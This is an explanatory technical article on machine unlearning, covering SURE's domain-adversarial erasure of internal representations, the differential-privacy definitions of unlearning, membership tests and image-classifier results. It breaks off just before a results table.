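# Selective unlearning by adversarial training on a network's internal representations

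## What it means to remove something from a trained network

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or something the model learned from them, no longer affect it, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most methods push the model towards different outputs on the unwanted data. A smaller group of methods changes the activations inside the network, by training it against a second, much smaller network that learns to identify the unwanted data from those activations alone. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, called SURE.

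Much of the early work on unlearning had a legal motive. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". If a company trained a model on unlawfully obtained personal data, regulators may order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Board. Other people want to repair a model, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge or the influence of mislabelled images.

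### Where a network keeps what it learned

An image classifier computes its answer in two stages. Many layers of arithmetic, the feature extractor, turn the pixels x into a vector of numbers φ(x), the image's features or representation. One last layer, the classifier head, multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b for each class. In the notation of Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, the whole network is

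f(x) = W φ(x) + b,

with one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The two parts differ greatly in size. In ResNet-18, the standard image network of the main SURE experiments, φ(x) has 512 entries, so a head for ten classes has 5,130 parameters. The extractor has about eleven million.

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all these moves, but one cannot simply subtract a single photograph's contribution, because the size and direction of each move depend on where the weights stood at the time, and so on every batch before it. Removing one photograph from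 the tenth batch would slightly change all the later moves. The finished network contains no record of that photograph's share. Deleting the image file after training leaves the weights unchanged. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that an outsider who can query the model can often still recover information about the deleted data.

Not every model has this problem. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) built classifiers whose features come from hand-designed filters, fixed before training. Only the head depends on the training examples, and a formula gives its weights directly: W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G and B are sums with one term per example and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. To delete a photograph, one subtracts its terms from both sums and solves again. In 2,400 test deletions, this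 matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error. But the hand-designed model is less accurate. It gets 49% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, while the trained networks of Gao and colleagues get about 94%. Using features from a large pretrained network raises the figure to 98%, but the guarantee of exact deletion then doesn't cover the pretraining data. Unlearning is difficult mostly because of the trained feature extractor, which is also the part that makes deep networks accurate.

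### The retrained model

A removal request divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Researchers usually also keep a held-out set of examples the network never trained on. The usual standard for unlearning is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so that the forget set has no influence on it. This network is called the retrained model or, in some papers, the oracle.

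Two retrained models will have different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. Unlearning is therefore defined by comparing the distribution of models that retraining might produce with the distribution that the unlearning procedure might produce. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are the same. Approximate unlearning changes the existing network until it resembles a retrained one, with a fraction of the computation. For deep networks, the only known way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference.

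A model retrained without the forget set can still classify many of the examples in it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a memorization score due to Vitaly Feldman. For one training example, the score is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its given label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores close to one, because a network can learn to answer "chair" for it only by training on that picture. An ordinary cat picture among thousands scores close to zero, because the network can learn to classify it from the others. Removing the ordinary picture should therefore change almost nothing, and a method that makes the network misclassify it has removed more than retraining would.

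### How close is close enough

Approximate unlearning needs a measure of "resembles". The common one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Write A for the training procedure, D for the training data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure. Retraining yields a random model R = A(D without F), and unlearning yields a random model V = U(A(D), F). The procedure U is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every forget set F of the given size and every set B of possible outcomes,

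Pr[V in B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R in B] + δ, and

Pr[R in B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V in B] + δ.

The set B can be any observable outcome, such as "the model misclassifies this photograph" or "the third weight exceeds 0.2". The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so if 2% of retrained models misclassify a certain photograph, at most 2.2% of unlearned ones may (taking δ as zero). At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. The number δ is added to this limit to allow for events that retraining would never produce. With δ = 0.001, a procedure could return the original network unchanged once in a thousand runs and still qualify, so δ must be very small. The second inequality ensures that outcomes common among retrained models are not much rarer among unlearned ones. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

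The definition also limits how reliably anyone can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose an examiner uses a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models as unlearned. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the same test can flag at most 2.7% of unlearned models. At ε = 50, the bound is far above 100%, so it places no limit on how many unlearned models the test can flag.

Proofs of small ε are scarce for deep networks because most require a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to settle in, and deep networks' losses are not convex. For methods without a proof, Sarmasarkar and colleagues estimated a lower bound on ε. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model and unlearns part of its data, each time choosing at random which batches to put in the forget set, and then guesses the choice from the unlearned model. The more often it guesses right, the larger ε must be. The lower bounds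 frequently exceeded 50 to 60 for common methods without proofs, such as further training on the retain set or increasing the loss on the forget set, but were very small for methods with proofs. A low bound is consistent with a guarantee but doesn't prove it, and the auditor knew the starting weights and the order of the data, which is more than most attackers would know. Still, at values above 50, the definition provides no practical guarantee for those methods.

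The definition of exact unlearning covers only the new model, but comparing it with a saved copy of the old one can help someone infer which records were deleted. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues made exact deletions and gave a tester both models, the tester ranked a deleted record above an undeleted one 89 to 98% of the time.

### Kinds of request

People ask for quite different things under the heading of unlearning, and a retrained model exists for only some of them.

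| Request | Example | Is there a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered examples | 1,000 photographs from all ten classes, whose owners withdrew consent | Yes |
| Part of a class | 100 of the 5,000 dog photographs | Yes |
| A whole class | Every dog photograph | Yes |
| An attribute | Gender, in a network that detects smiles; scanner type, in a network that reads brain scans | No natural one |
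| A body of knowledge | How to grow a pathogen, in a language model | Only if someone can identify all the data behind it |

Whether the data to be removed is scattered examples, part of a class or a whole class, one can always retrain on the remaining examples, but the resulting models differ greatly. A network retrained without 100 dog images learns what dogs look like from the other 4,900 and will probably label most of the missing 100 correctly. A network retrained without any dog images gets no training that would lead it to answer "dog". When Gao and colleagues retrained without one class of CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class was zero.

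Training on a set of examples can also affect a model's behavior well beyond those examples. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack the improvement, and so should the unlearned one. Refusing to answer the problems in the forget set would not be enough. Conversely, if facts in the forget set also appear in the retain set, the retrained model can still state them, and the unlearned model may as well.

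Removing an attribute is harder to define than removing examples, because the attribute may not be confined to one part of the data. Every brain scan, for instance, comes from some type of scanner. Deleting all the photographs of women would produce a network with no experience of women, but it would not make the network's features blind to gender. People who remove attributes therefore require that a predictor be unable to recover the attribute from the features. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this guarantee may hold only against a chosen type of predictor, such as a linear one, and that it does not require the network to match a retrained model.

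Triantafillou and colleagues define the removal of a body of knowledge by reference to a model trained without any of the examples that express it. The person requesting the removal can usually supply only a sample of those examples, so the method has to generalise to the rest. Finding every relevant text is rarely possible for a large language model, and for a capability as general as detecting edges in images, there may be no sensible subset of the data to leave out. Yoon and colleagues add that the boundary of a piece of knowledge is often a matter of policy. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. When the data to be forgotten is clearly defined but full retraining is infeasible, they suggest a substitute for the retrained model, such as a copy saved before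 the disputed data was introduced.

Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues make similar distinctions but use the word "unlearning" in opposite ways. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing listed examples. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and want "unlearning" to mean removing the whole concept. The distinction matters in practice because a method can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only part of it.

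### Membership tests

A membership test, or membership inference attack, is an attempt to tell from a trained model whether a given example was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives an example from the training set or a new one from the same source, and the tester, who can query the model, guesses which. The simplest strategy, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom and colleagues, 2017), is to guess "member" whenever the model's loss on the example is below some threshold. This works because training lowers the loss on the training examples, so they usually end up with a lower loss than comparable new ones. Carlini and colleagues tried this strategy on a network they had trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it was right 60% of the time,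 compared with 50% for random guessing. The test works best on networks that overfit, meaning that they do much better on their training data than on new data, although *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that even networks that do not overfit can leak information about a small subset of their training data. To check unlearning, one runs the test on the forget set and compares the result with the same test on a retrained model.

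### Why the hidden layers matter

The weights of the extractor determine the features, the features and the head determine the scores, and the scores and the correct label determine the loss on an example. Each step can discard information about how the network was trained but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality, and it applies to (ε, δ)-closeness. Any event about the features or losses, such as "the average loss on the forget set is below 0.1", is also an event about the weights, because the weights determine whether it occurs. If the two inequalities hold for every event about the weights, they therefore hold for every event about the features or losses, so closeness in the weights guarantees closeness in both.

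Matching outputs do not guarantee matching weights. Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that comparing losses may therefore give a more optimistic picture of unlearning than comparing weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a model can pass every test of its outputs while retaining everything that was readable from the original network's features. They take any model that passes, add a full copy of those features to its hidden layers, and connect the copy to the output with weights of zero, which leaves the outputs unchanged on every input. A simpler example is deleting the output for "dog" from a classifier head, which reduces accuracy on dogs to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that features of a forgotten class survive in this way under several published methods.

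Comparing weights directly is awkward because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Features are easier to work with because they have far fewer dimensions than the weights, and one can test what information they contain without matching neurons one by one.

How much this matters depends on who has access to what. Someone who can only send images to an online service sees scores or labels, so a match in the outputs may be all that matters to them. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls such a match weak unlearning and notes that it guarantees nothing about the internal parameters. Anyone who has the weights, whether through a public release, theft or an official audit, can run the feature extractor on any photograph and read φ(x) directly.

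Researchers disagreed for some time about whether access to the weights helps a membership tester. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under certain assumptions the best possible test depends only on the loss, so access to the weights adds nothing. The proof assumes that the probability of ending training at particular weights depends on those weights only through the training loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch procedure that trains ordinary networks, where the gradient and the curvature of the loss also matter. On a dataset of shopping records, their weight-based test ranked a member above a non-member 70% of the time, against 64% for a leading test that uses only outputs. On a simplified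 digit-recognition task it did slightly worse, at 54% against 57%. It also needed to know every other record in the training set, and the models were tiny by current standards. The theoretical case for using the weights is therefore stronger at present than the measured gain in membership testing.

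## Training a network against a discriminator on its features

SURE's discriminator, a small second network, estimates from the features φ(x) the probability that the image x came from the forget set rather than the held-out set. Training then changes the feature extractor until the discriminator does no better than chance. The target is chance because a retrained model has trained on neither group, so if both groups are random samples from the same population, its features for them follow the same distribution. The original network has trained on the forget set but not the held-out set, and its features for the two may differ for that reason alone. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) sets a similar goal for a model's outputs, namely that performance on the forget set should approximate performance on held-out data.

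### Domain-adversarial training

The procedure comes from domain adaptation, where someone has labelled images of one kind (the source domain) and needs to classify unlabelled images of another kind (the target domain). For example, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) generated about 500,000 images of numbers from computer fonts and wanted a network trained on them to read house numbers in street photographs.

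Their method follows from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. The theorem bounds the error on the target domain by the sum of the error on the source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and terms that depend on the sample size and on whether any single classifier could do well on both domains. To estimate the measure, one trains a classifier to identify the domain and computes 2(1 − 2e), where e is its error rate on fresh examples. The result is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. Features that don't reveal the domain therefore make this measure small.

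To obtain such features, Ganin and colleagues trained a feature extractor, a classifier head and a discriminator together. The extractor and head learn to classify the labelled source images. The discriminator learns to tell from an image's features which of the two domains it came from. Each training step also moves the extractor's weights in the direction that raises the discriminator's loss. On the house numbers, this method closed almost 80% of the gap between training on the font images alone and training on labelled street photographs.

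Standard training software needs only one small addition to do this. In each step, the software computes the loss and then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The discriminator's weights come after the reversal layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and the discriminator improves. The extractor's weights come before it and receive the reversed gradient, so the same step changes them in a way that makes the discriminator worse.

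### What SURE changes

Sepahvand and colleagues kept this architecture and changed the data. Their discriminator compares the forget set, labeled 1, with the held-out set, labeled 0. The extractor and head also train on the retain set, as usual, but the discriminator never receives it. The original network trained on both the forget set and the retain set, so matching them would preserve the signs of training. The method doesn't use class labels for either the forget set or the held-out set. The extractor and head start from the trained network's weights, and the discriminator, which has two fully connected layers, starts from random ones.

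Write F for the forget set, H for the held-out set and g(z) for the discriminator's output, its estimate of the probability that the features z came from F. The two losses are

L_retain = average over the retain set of −log(probability of the correct class), and

L_disc = average over F of −log g(φ(x)) + average over H of −log(1 − g(φ(x))).

Taking a separate average over each group gives the two equal weight even if one is larger. Now let θ stand for the extractor's weights, ω for the head's and ψ for the discriminator's. A constant λ sets the importance of the discriminator loss in the combined objective:

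E(θ, ω, ψ) = L_retain(θ, ω) − λ L_disc(θ, ψ).

Training seeks a saddle point of E. At a saddle point, no change to the extractor and head would lower E while the discriminator stays as it is, and no change to the discriminator would raise E while the extractor and head stay as they are. Because L_disc has a minus sign, raising E by changing the discriminator means making the discriminator more accurate. With learning rate μ, the three updates are

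θ ← θ − μ (∂L_retain/∂θ − λ ∂L_disc/∂θ),

ω ← ω − μ ∂L_retain/∂ω, and

ψ ← ψ − μλ ∂L_disc/∂ψ.

The minus sign before λ in the update for θ is the gradient reversal. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
Given: a trained extractor (weights θ) and head (weights ω),
       the retain set, the forget set F, the held-out set H,
       a learning rate μ and a weight λ

Set the discriminator's weights ψ at random
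Repeat until the stopping rule is met:
    Draw a batch from the retain set, with class labels
    Draw a batch from F and an equally large batch from H
    Compute the features of all three batches
    Compute L_retain from the retain batch
    Compute L_disc from the F and H batches
    Compute the gradients of both losses
    Update ψ to lower L_disc
    Update ω to lower L_retain
    Update θ to lower L_retain and raise L_disc
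Discard the discriminator
```

Sepahvand and colleagues searched for good settings separately for two kinds of request. An epoch here is one pass through the data.

| Setting | Scattered examples | Part of a class, or a whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the forget set during the search | 5,000 | 500 |
| Learning rate μ | 0.045 | 0.0372 |
| Weight α of the retain loss | 0.807 | 0.4241 |
| Batch size for the forget set | 256 | 128 |
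| Epoch at which the learning rate drops | 10 | 4 |

They trained the original network with a learning rate of 0.01, so unlearning starts at about four times that rate. The published settings give α, the weight of the retain loss, instead of λ. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models under the name REPO and gives the discriminator loss the weight 1 − α. If the same holds for SURE, λ is (1 − α)/α, or about 0.24 for scattered examples and 1.36 for classes. REPO also uses a separate learning rate for the discriminator.

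### Why the two sets of features converge

The mathematical argument comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) worked out what happens when the discriminator is optimal in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and their argument also applies to features.

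Let p(z) be the density of the forget set's features at the point z, and q(z) the density of the held-out set's features. The point z contributes

−p(z) log g(z) − q(z) log(1 − g(z))

to the discriminator's loss. The derivative of this expression with respect to g(z) is −p(z)/g(z) + q(z)/(1 − g(z)), which is zero when

g*(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

So where forget features are three times as dense as held-out features, the best output is 3/4. Putting g* back into the loss and writing m for the average density (p + q)/2 gives

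L_disc = 2 log 2 − KL(p‖m) − KL(q‖m) = 2 log 2 − 2 JS(p, q).

KL(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over points drawn from p. It is zero only when p and m are the same. JS(p, q) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. It is zero when the groups have identical distributions, and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap.

When the discriminator is optimal, an extractor that raises L_disc therefore lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' feature distributions. The optimal discriminator changes as the features move, but the gradient computed with the discriminator held fixed is still correct, because the loss is flat with respect to the discriminator at its optimum. When the two distributions are equal, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the loss on each example is log 2.

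The proof that this process ends in equality assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is fully trained before every step. Goodfellow and colleagues instead made one discriminator update for each generator update, as SURE does for each extractor update. They wrote that fully training the discriminator at every step would take too much computation and lead to overfitting on a finite dataset. But they also warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator can then collapse many different inputs onto one output. In SURE, the equivalent would be forget features clustering around a single point that the current discriminator rates as held-out. The retain loss may also favour different features, so the saddle point can be a compromise that leaves some difference between the groups.

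### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the features consist of a single number z. Held-out features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forget features follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The logarithm of the density ratio is

log(p(z)/q(z)) = z²/2 − (z − 2)²/2 = 2z − 2,

so the best discriminator is g*(z) = sigmoid(2z − 2), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

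For a forget image with z = 2, the discriminator outputs 0.88. The slope of its loss, −log g(z), is −2 × (1 − 0.88), or about −0.24, so the loss falls as z rises. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore increase z and make the image easier to identify. The reversal layer changes the slope to +0.24, so the same descent step decreases z and moves the image towards the held-out mean at 0.

The objective pushes a held-out image at z = 0 equally hard in the other direction, towards the forget set. If every feature could move freely, the two groups would meet halfway, at z = 1. In a real network, the images share the extractor's weights and the retain loss limits how far those weights can move, so the groups will meet somewhere else. The objective still changes the features of held-out images, even though the unlearning request doesn't cover them.

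The strength of the push depends on how far apart the groups are. If their means are a distance d apart, the slope at the forget mean has size d × (1 − g).

| Distance between the means | Best discriminator's output at the forget mean | Size of the push there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.999996 | 0.00002 |

A discriminator can be too good to train against. The push fades as the groups come together, as it should, but it also fades when they are far apart, which is where the extractor has the most to change. At a distance of 5, the discriminator is so confident about a typical forget image that moving the image slightly makes no noticeable difference to the loss.

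Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this problem is general. If two distributions occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero throughout both regions. The closer a trained discriminator comes to it, the smaller the gradient that reaches the other network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however near the regions are to each other, so it provides no gradient for bringing them together. They also trained new discriminators against frozen image generators. Even when the generator had been trained for 25 epochs and its images looked remarkably good, a new discriminator soon reached almost 100% accuracy, in some cases within 50 steps.

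One remedy is to train the extractor with swapped labels, so that it lowers the discriminator's loss on the wrong labels instead of raising the loss on the correct ones. For a forget image at z = 5 with the means 5 apart, the slope is about 5 instead of 0.00002. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this version for generators, and Ganin and colleagues noted that it would also work in domain-adversarial training. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) recommends it because a discriminator trained with plain reversal tends to converge early, after which the gradient vanishes. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that with swapped labels the updates become very unstable as the discriminator improves. SURE uses plain reversal, so it depends on the discriminator not becoming too accurate.

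Plain reversal also handles outliers badly. With the means 5 apart, a rare forget image at z = 0 already looks exactly like held-out data, yet it gets a gradient of about 5, roughly 270,000 times as large as a typical forget image gets. One such image can dominate a batch. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, describes training that became unstable when an outlier produced a very large gradient. It also describes the usual fix, capping the gradient from the discriminator.

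Most forget sets are small enough that SURE's discriminator could become too good. The features of the forget and held-out images probably overlap a good deal at the start, because the images are of the same kinds and differ only in whether the network trained on them. But in a space of 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 200 points in almost any arrangement, whatever their labels. A discriminator given 100 forget images and 100 held-out images can therefore separate them perfectly by memorising them, even if the two distributions are identical. The extractor would then be working against differences that have nothing to do with training. This is a reason to keep the discriminator small and to train it for only a few steps at a time.

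### Choosing the held-out set

In theory, the held-out set should differ from the forget set only in that the network never trained on it. Any other difference will also help the discriminator tell the sets apart, and the extractor will learn to hide it. Sepahvand and colleagues drew both sets from the same distribution.

Differences in class are the clearest case. Suppose the forget set consists of 100 dog photographs, while only 10% of the held-out images show dogs. The discriminator can then do well just by recognising dogs. If the extractor defeats it completely, both groups have the same distribution of features, so the head must predict "dog" for the same share s of each. Its error rate is then 1 − s on the forget set and at least s − 0.1 on the held-out set, for a total of at least 90 percentage points. A network retrained on the other 4,900 dog photographs would make few errors on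 either group. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on this combined error for any method that makes features indistinguishable across domains with different class proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that in such cases better alignment means a larger combined error. In SURE, the retain loss would oppose the adversarial loss, since the retain set contains dogs.

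The held-out images may differ from the forget set even when their classes match. If the forget set contains the pictures of one photographer who withdrew consent, the discriminator may learn to recognise that person's camera or favourite lighting. Retraining a network without those pictures would not train it to ignore these features. Ideally, the held-out images would come from the same photographer, but someone who has to delete a person's data cannot reasonably ask that person for more.

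Removing a whole class raises a different difficulty. If the forget set contains every dog photograph in the training data, held-out images from the same distribution also show dogs. The original network recognises dogs it has not seen before, so both groups may end up with similar features that clearly identify them as dogs. The discriminator would then do no better than chance even though the network still recognises dogs, and L_disc does not prevent this. The network could still stop recognising dogs because the retain set contains none, and Sepahvand and colleagues report good results on whole classes. Their definition also allows held-out images from other classes, but a network retrained without dogs would not necessarily give dogs the features of those classes.

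Whatever the choice, training uses the held-out images, so testing the result later requires a separate sample of unseen images.

### Which layer and how strong a discriminator

SURE attaches its discriminator to the last layer of the extractor. If the two groups' feature distributions match exactly at that layer, their class score distributions also match, by the data processing inequality, but their feature distributions may still differ at earlier layers.

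Attaching the discriminator to an earlier layer would cover more of the network, but early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs, so they can't be changed as much without harm. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) instead attaches a separate discriminator to each of several layers and makes the discriminators larger with depth. For unlearning, this would add more losses to balance and more discriminators that can overfit a small forget set.

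The opposite problem to the vanishing gradient is a discriminator too weak to detect differences between forget and held-out features. Suppose training has packed the forget features closely together, so that they have standard deviation 1 while held-out features have standard deviation 2, and both have mean 0. A linear discriminator computes sigmoid(wz + b). Since both distributions are symmetric around 0, its best option is to output 1/2 everywhere, with a loss of log 2 per example, which gives the extractor no gradient. Yet a feature at z = 4 is about 200 times as likely to come from the held-out set, and a nonlinear discriminator could learn to use this difference.

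Ganin and colleagues point out that their theoretical guarantee requires the discriminator to be at least as flexible as the classifier head. In most of their image experiments it had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice they call arbitrary. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared two sizes when they used REPO to make GPT-2 Small, an early language model, less toxic. On test prompts outside the training distribution, the average toxicity score was 0.512 before the procedure, 0.240 with a linear discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. The model predicted ordinary text about equally well with either discriminator. The two-layer discriminator had only 16 hidden units, so a little flexibility helped, at least on that task. But defeating one discriminator doesn't guarantee that a new classifier will fail, even one with the same architecture.

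### The loss weight and the stopping point

If λ is too small, the retain loss dominates and the features of the forget set hardly change. If λ is too large, the extractor may destroy useful features. It could even give every image the same features, so that no discriminator could tell them apart. The retain loss prevents this, but only indirectly. It is usually close to zero by the end of ordinary training, and it protects only the images in the retain set. Accuracy on new images can therefore fall while the retain loss is still low, so accuracy needs to be monitored on separate data.

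In SURE's updates, λ also multiplies the discriminator's own step, so a small λ slows the discriminator down as well. This matters to anyone who wants to raise λ gradually. Ganin and colleagues did so because the discriminator starts out untrained and its early gradients are mostly noise. They used

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10t)) − 1,

where t is the fraction of training completed. This is 0 at the beginning, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They applied the formula only to the extractor and kept λ at 1 for the discriminator, since otherwise the discriminator would not have learned anything at first. An earlier paper on the method, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), put λ inside the reversal layer, which multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. This also leaves the discriminator's own step unaffected.

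Deciding when to stop is harder than in ordinary training, which can end once the loss on separate data stops falling. A discriminator loss of log 2 on each example may mean that the features match, but an untrained or overly weak discriminator also produces this loss. The loss can also rise and fall as the extractor and discriminator respond to each other. For instance, if the extractor moves the forget features past the held-out mean before the discriminator adjusts, the two groups separate again in the opposite direction.

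*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposes a better indicator, the duality gap. To compute it, one freezes the current pair of networks, trains the best possible opponent against each, and takes the difference between the resulting values of the objective. With networks of unlimited capacity, this gap is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a gap near zero means that the distributions nearly match. The full calculation would take a lot of computation for unlearning, but one can do part of it with little computation by freezing the extractor from time to time, training a new discriminator on some of the forget and held-out images, and testing it on the others.

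Sepahvand and colleagues reported results for the epoch with the best trade-off between unlearning and accuracy and, for comparison, the average over the five best epochs. Researchers can judge that trade-off against a retrained model, but a company that wants to avoid retraining has no such model and would have to choose the epoch some other way, for example by stopping when the losses on the forget set resemble those on a fresh held-out sample.

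### Differences the objective can miss

Even a perfect match between the groups does not mean that each image has the features a retrained model would give it. L_disc depends only on the overall distribution of forget features, so it would stay the same if two forget images swapped features. Suppose a retrained network misclassifies 10 of 100 forget images, mostly unusual or mislabelled ones. An unlearned network that misclassifies 10 different images has the same accuracy but differs from the retrained network on 20 images. It may have damaged its knowledge of ordinary images while keeping what it memorised about the unusual ones, whose removal matters most. Detecting this requires tests on individual examples.

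For this reason, *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats the images in the forget set differently. It trains a classifier to tell whether an image is easy, meaning a model can classify it correctly by generalising from other images, or hard, meaning it cannot. The classifier relies partly on where the image lies relative to the boundary between classes. SURE's objective has no comparable term for individual images.

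Using one discriminator for all classes leaves another gap, because the discriminator receives the features without the class labels. Suppose the forget set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and the network classifies them all correctly because it trained on them. In a held-out set of the same size, five cats have dog-like features and five dogs have cat-like features. Both sets then contain 100 images with cat-like features and 100 with dog-like features, so the two distributions can be identical, leaving the discriminator at chance. But the network's accuracy is 100% on the forget set and 95% on the held-out set, and someone who knows the labels could use the difference in a membership test. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports the same criticism of domain adaptation with a single discriminator, which aligns the domains as a whole and ignores the separate clusters within them.

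Sepahvand and colleagues suggest a separate discriminator for each class as future work, though for a different reason. SURE needs more updates than other methods, especially when the forget set is spread across all classes, and a discriminator that only has to compare forget cats with held-out cats might learn faster. It would also detect the difference in the example above, where all 100 forget cats have cat-like features but only 95 of the held-out cats do. However, several discriminators take more computation to train and more memory to store, and they need labelled held-out images. Each one also has fewer examples to learn from. A forget set of 1,000 images spread across the ten CIFAR-10 classes leaves about 100 for each discriminator, few enough for it to memorise.

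## What the method achieved on image classifiers

Sepahvand and colleagues ran most of their tests of SURE on CIFAR-10. They trained one ResNet-18 for 150 epochs, used it as the starting point for every unlearning method, and compared the results with networks retrained without the forget set. They tested three kinds of request: forgetting 1,000 images drawn at random from all ten classes, 100 images from one class, and that entire class. They chose the class at random, and it was dogs (class 5).

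The results are averages over five runs with different forget sets but the same original network. The spread between runs therefore reflects the choice of images to forget and doesn't measure how much the results would vary with another original network or another class.

The networks overfit heavily because Sepahvand and colleagues trained them without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that usually helps a network generalise. In one experiment, a network misclassified 0.08% of the retained images after unlearning but 22.75% of the test images. Gao and colleagues' networks misclassified about 6% of test images on the same dataset. Before unlearning, a network that overfits this much correctly classifies almost every image it is meant to forget, while one retrained without those images probably gets only about three-quarters of them right, so unlearning had a large difference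 to close.

### The competing methods

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set alone |
| L1-sparse | Fine-tunes with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set |
| Bad teacher | Trains a copy to imitate the original on the retain set and a network with random weights on the forget set |
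| Random labels | Trains on the forget set with randomly chosen labels |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set |
| Boundary expansion | Assigns the forget images to a new, extra class and then deletes that class |
| Boundary shrinking | Gives each forget image the label of a similar image from another class |

NegGrad and the two boundary methods were too unstable in their original form, so Sepahvand and colleagues added the ordinary loss on the retain set to all three.

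Every method was tuned separately with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. This is fairer than running the competitors with default settings. The comparison also provides some evidence that the discriminator helps, since fine-tuning is roughly SURE without a discriminator and did worse. But for removing images from a class, the search gave SURE a learning rate about fifteen times as high as fine-tuning's, and large steps can make a network lose what it has memorised even without a discriminator. Running SURE at the same learning rate with the discriminator switched off would separate the two effects.

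### Accuracy compared with a retrained model

The main results are gaps, meaning absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained one. The ideal gap is zero, and a gap doesn't show which model was more accurate. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the four best methods on the task of forgetting some of the dog images. The last column covers only test images of dogs.

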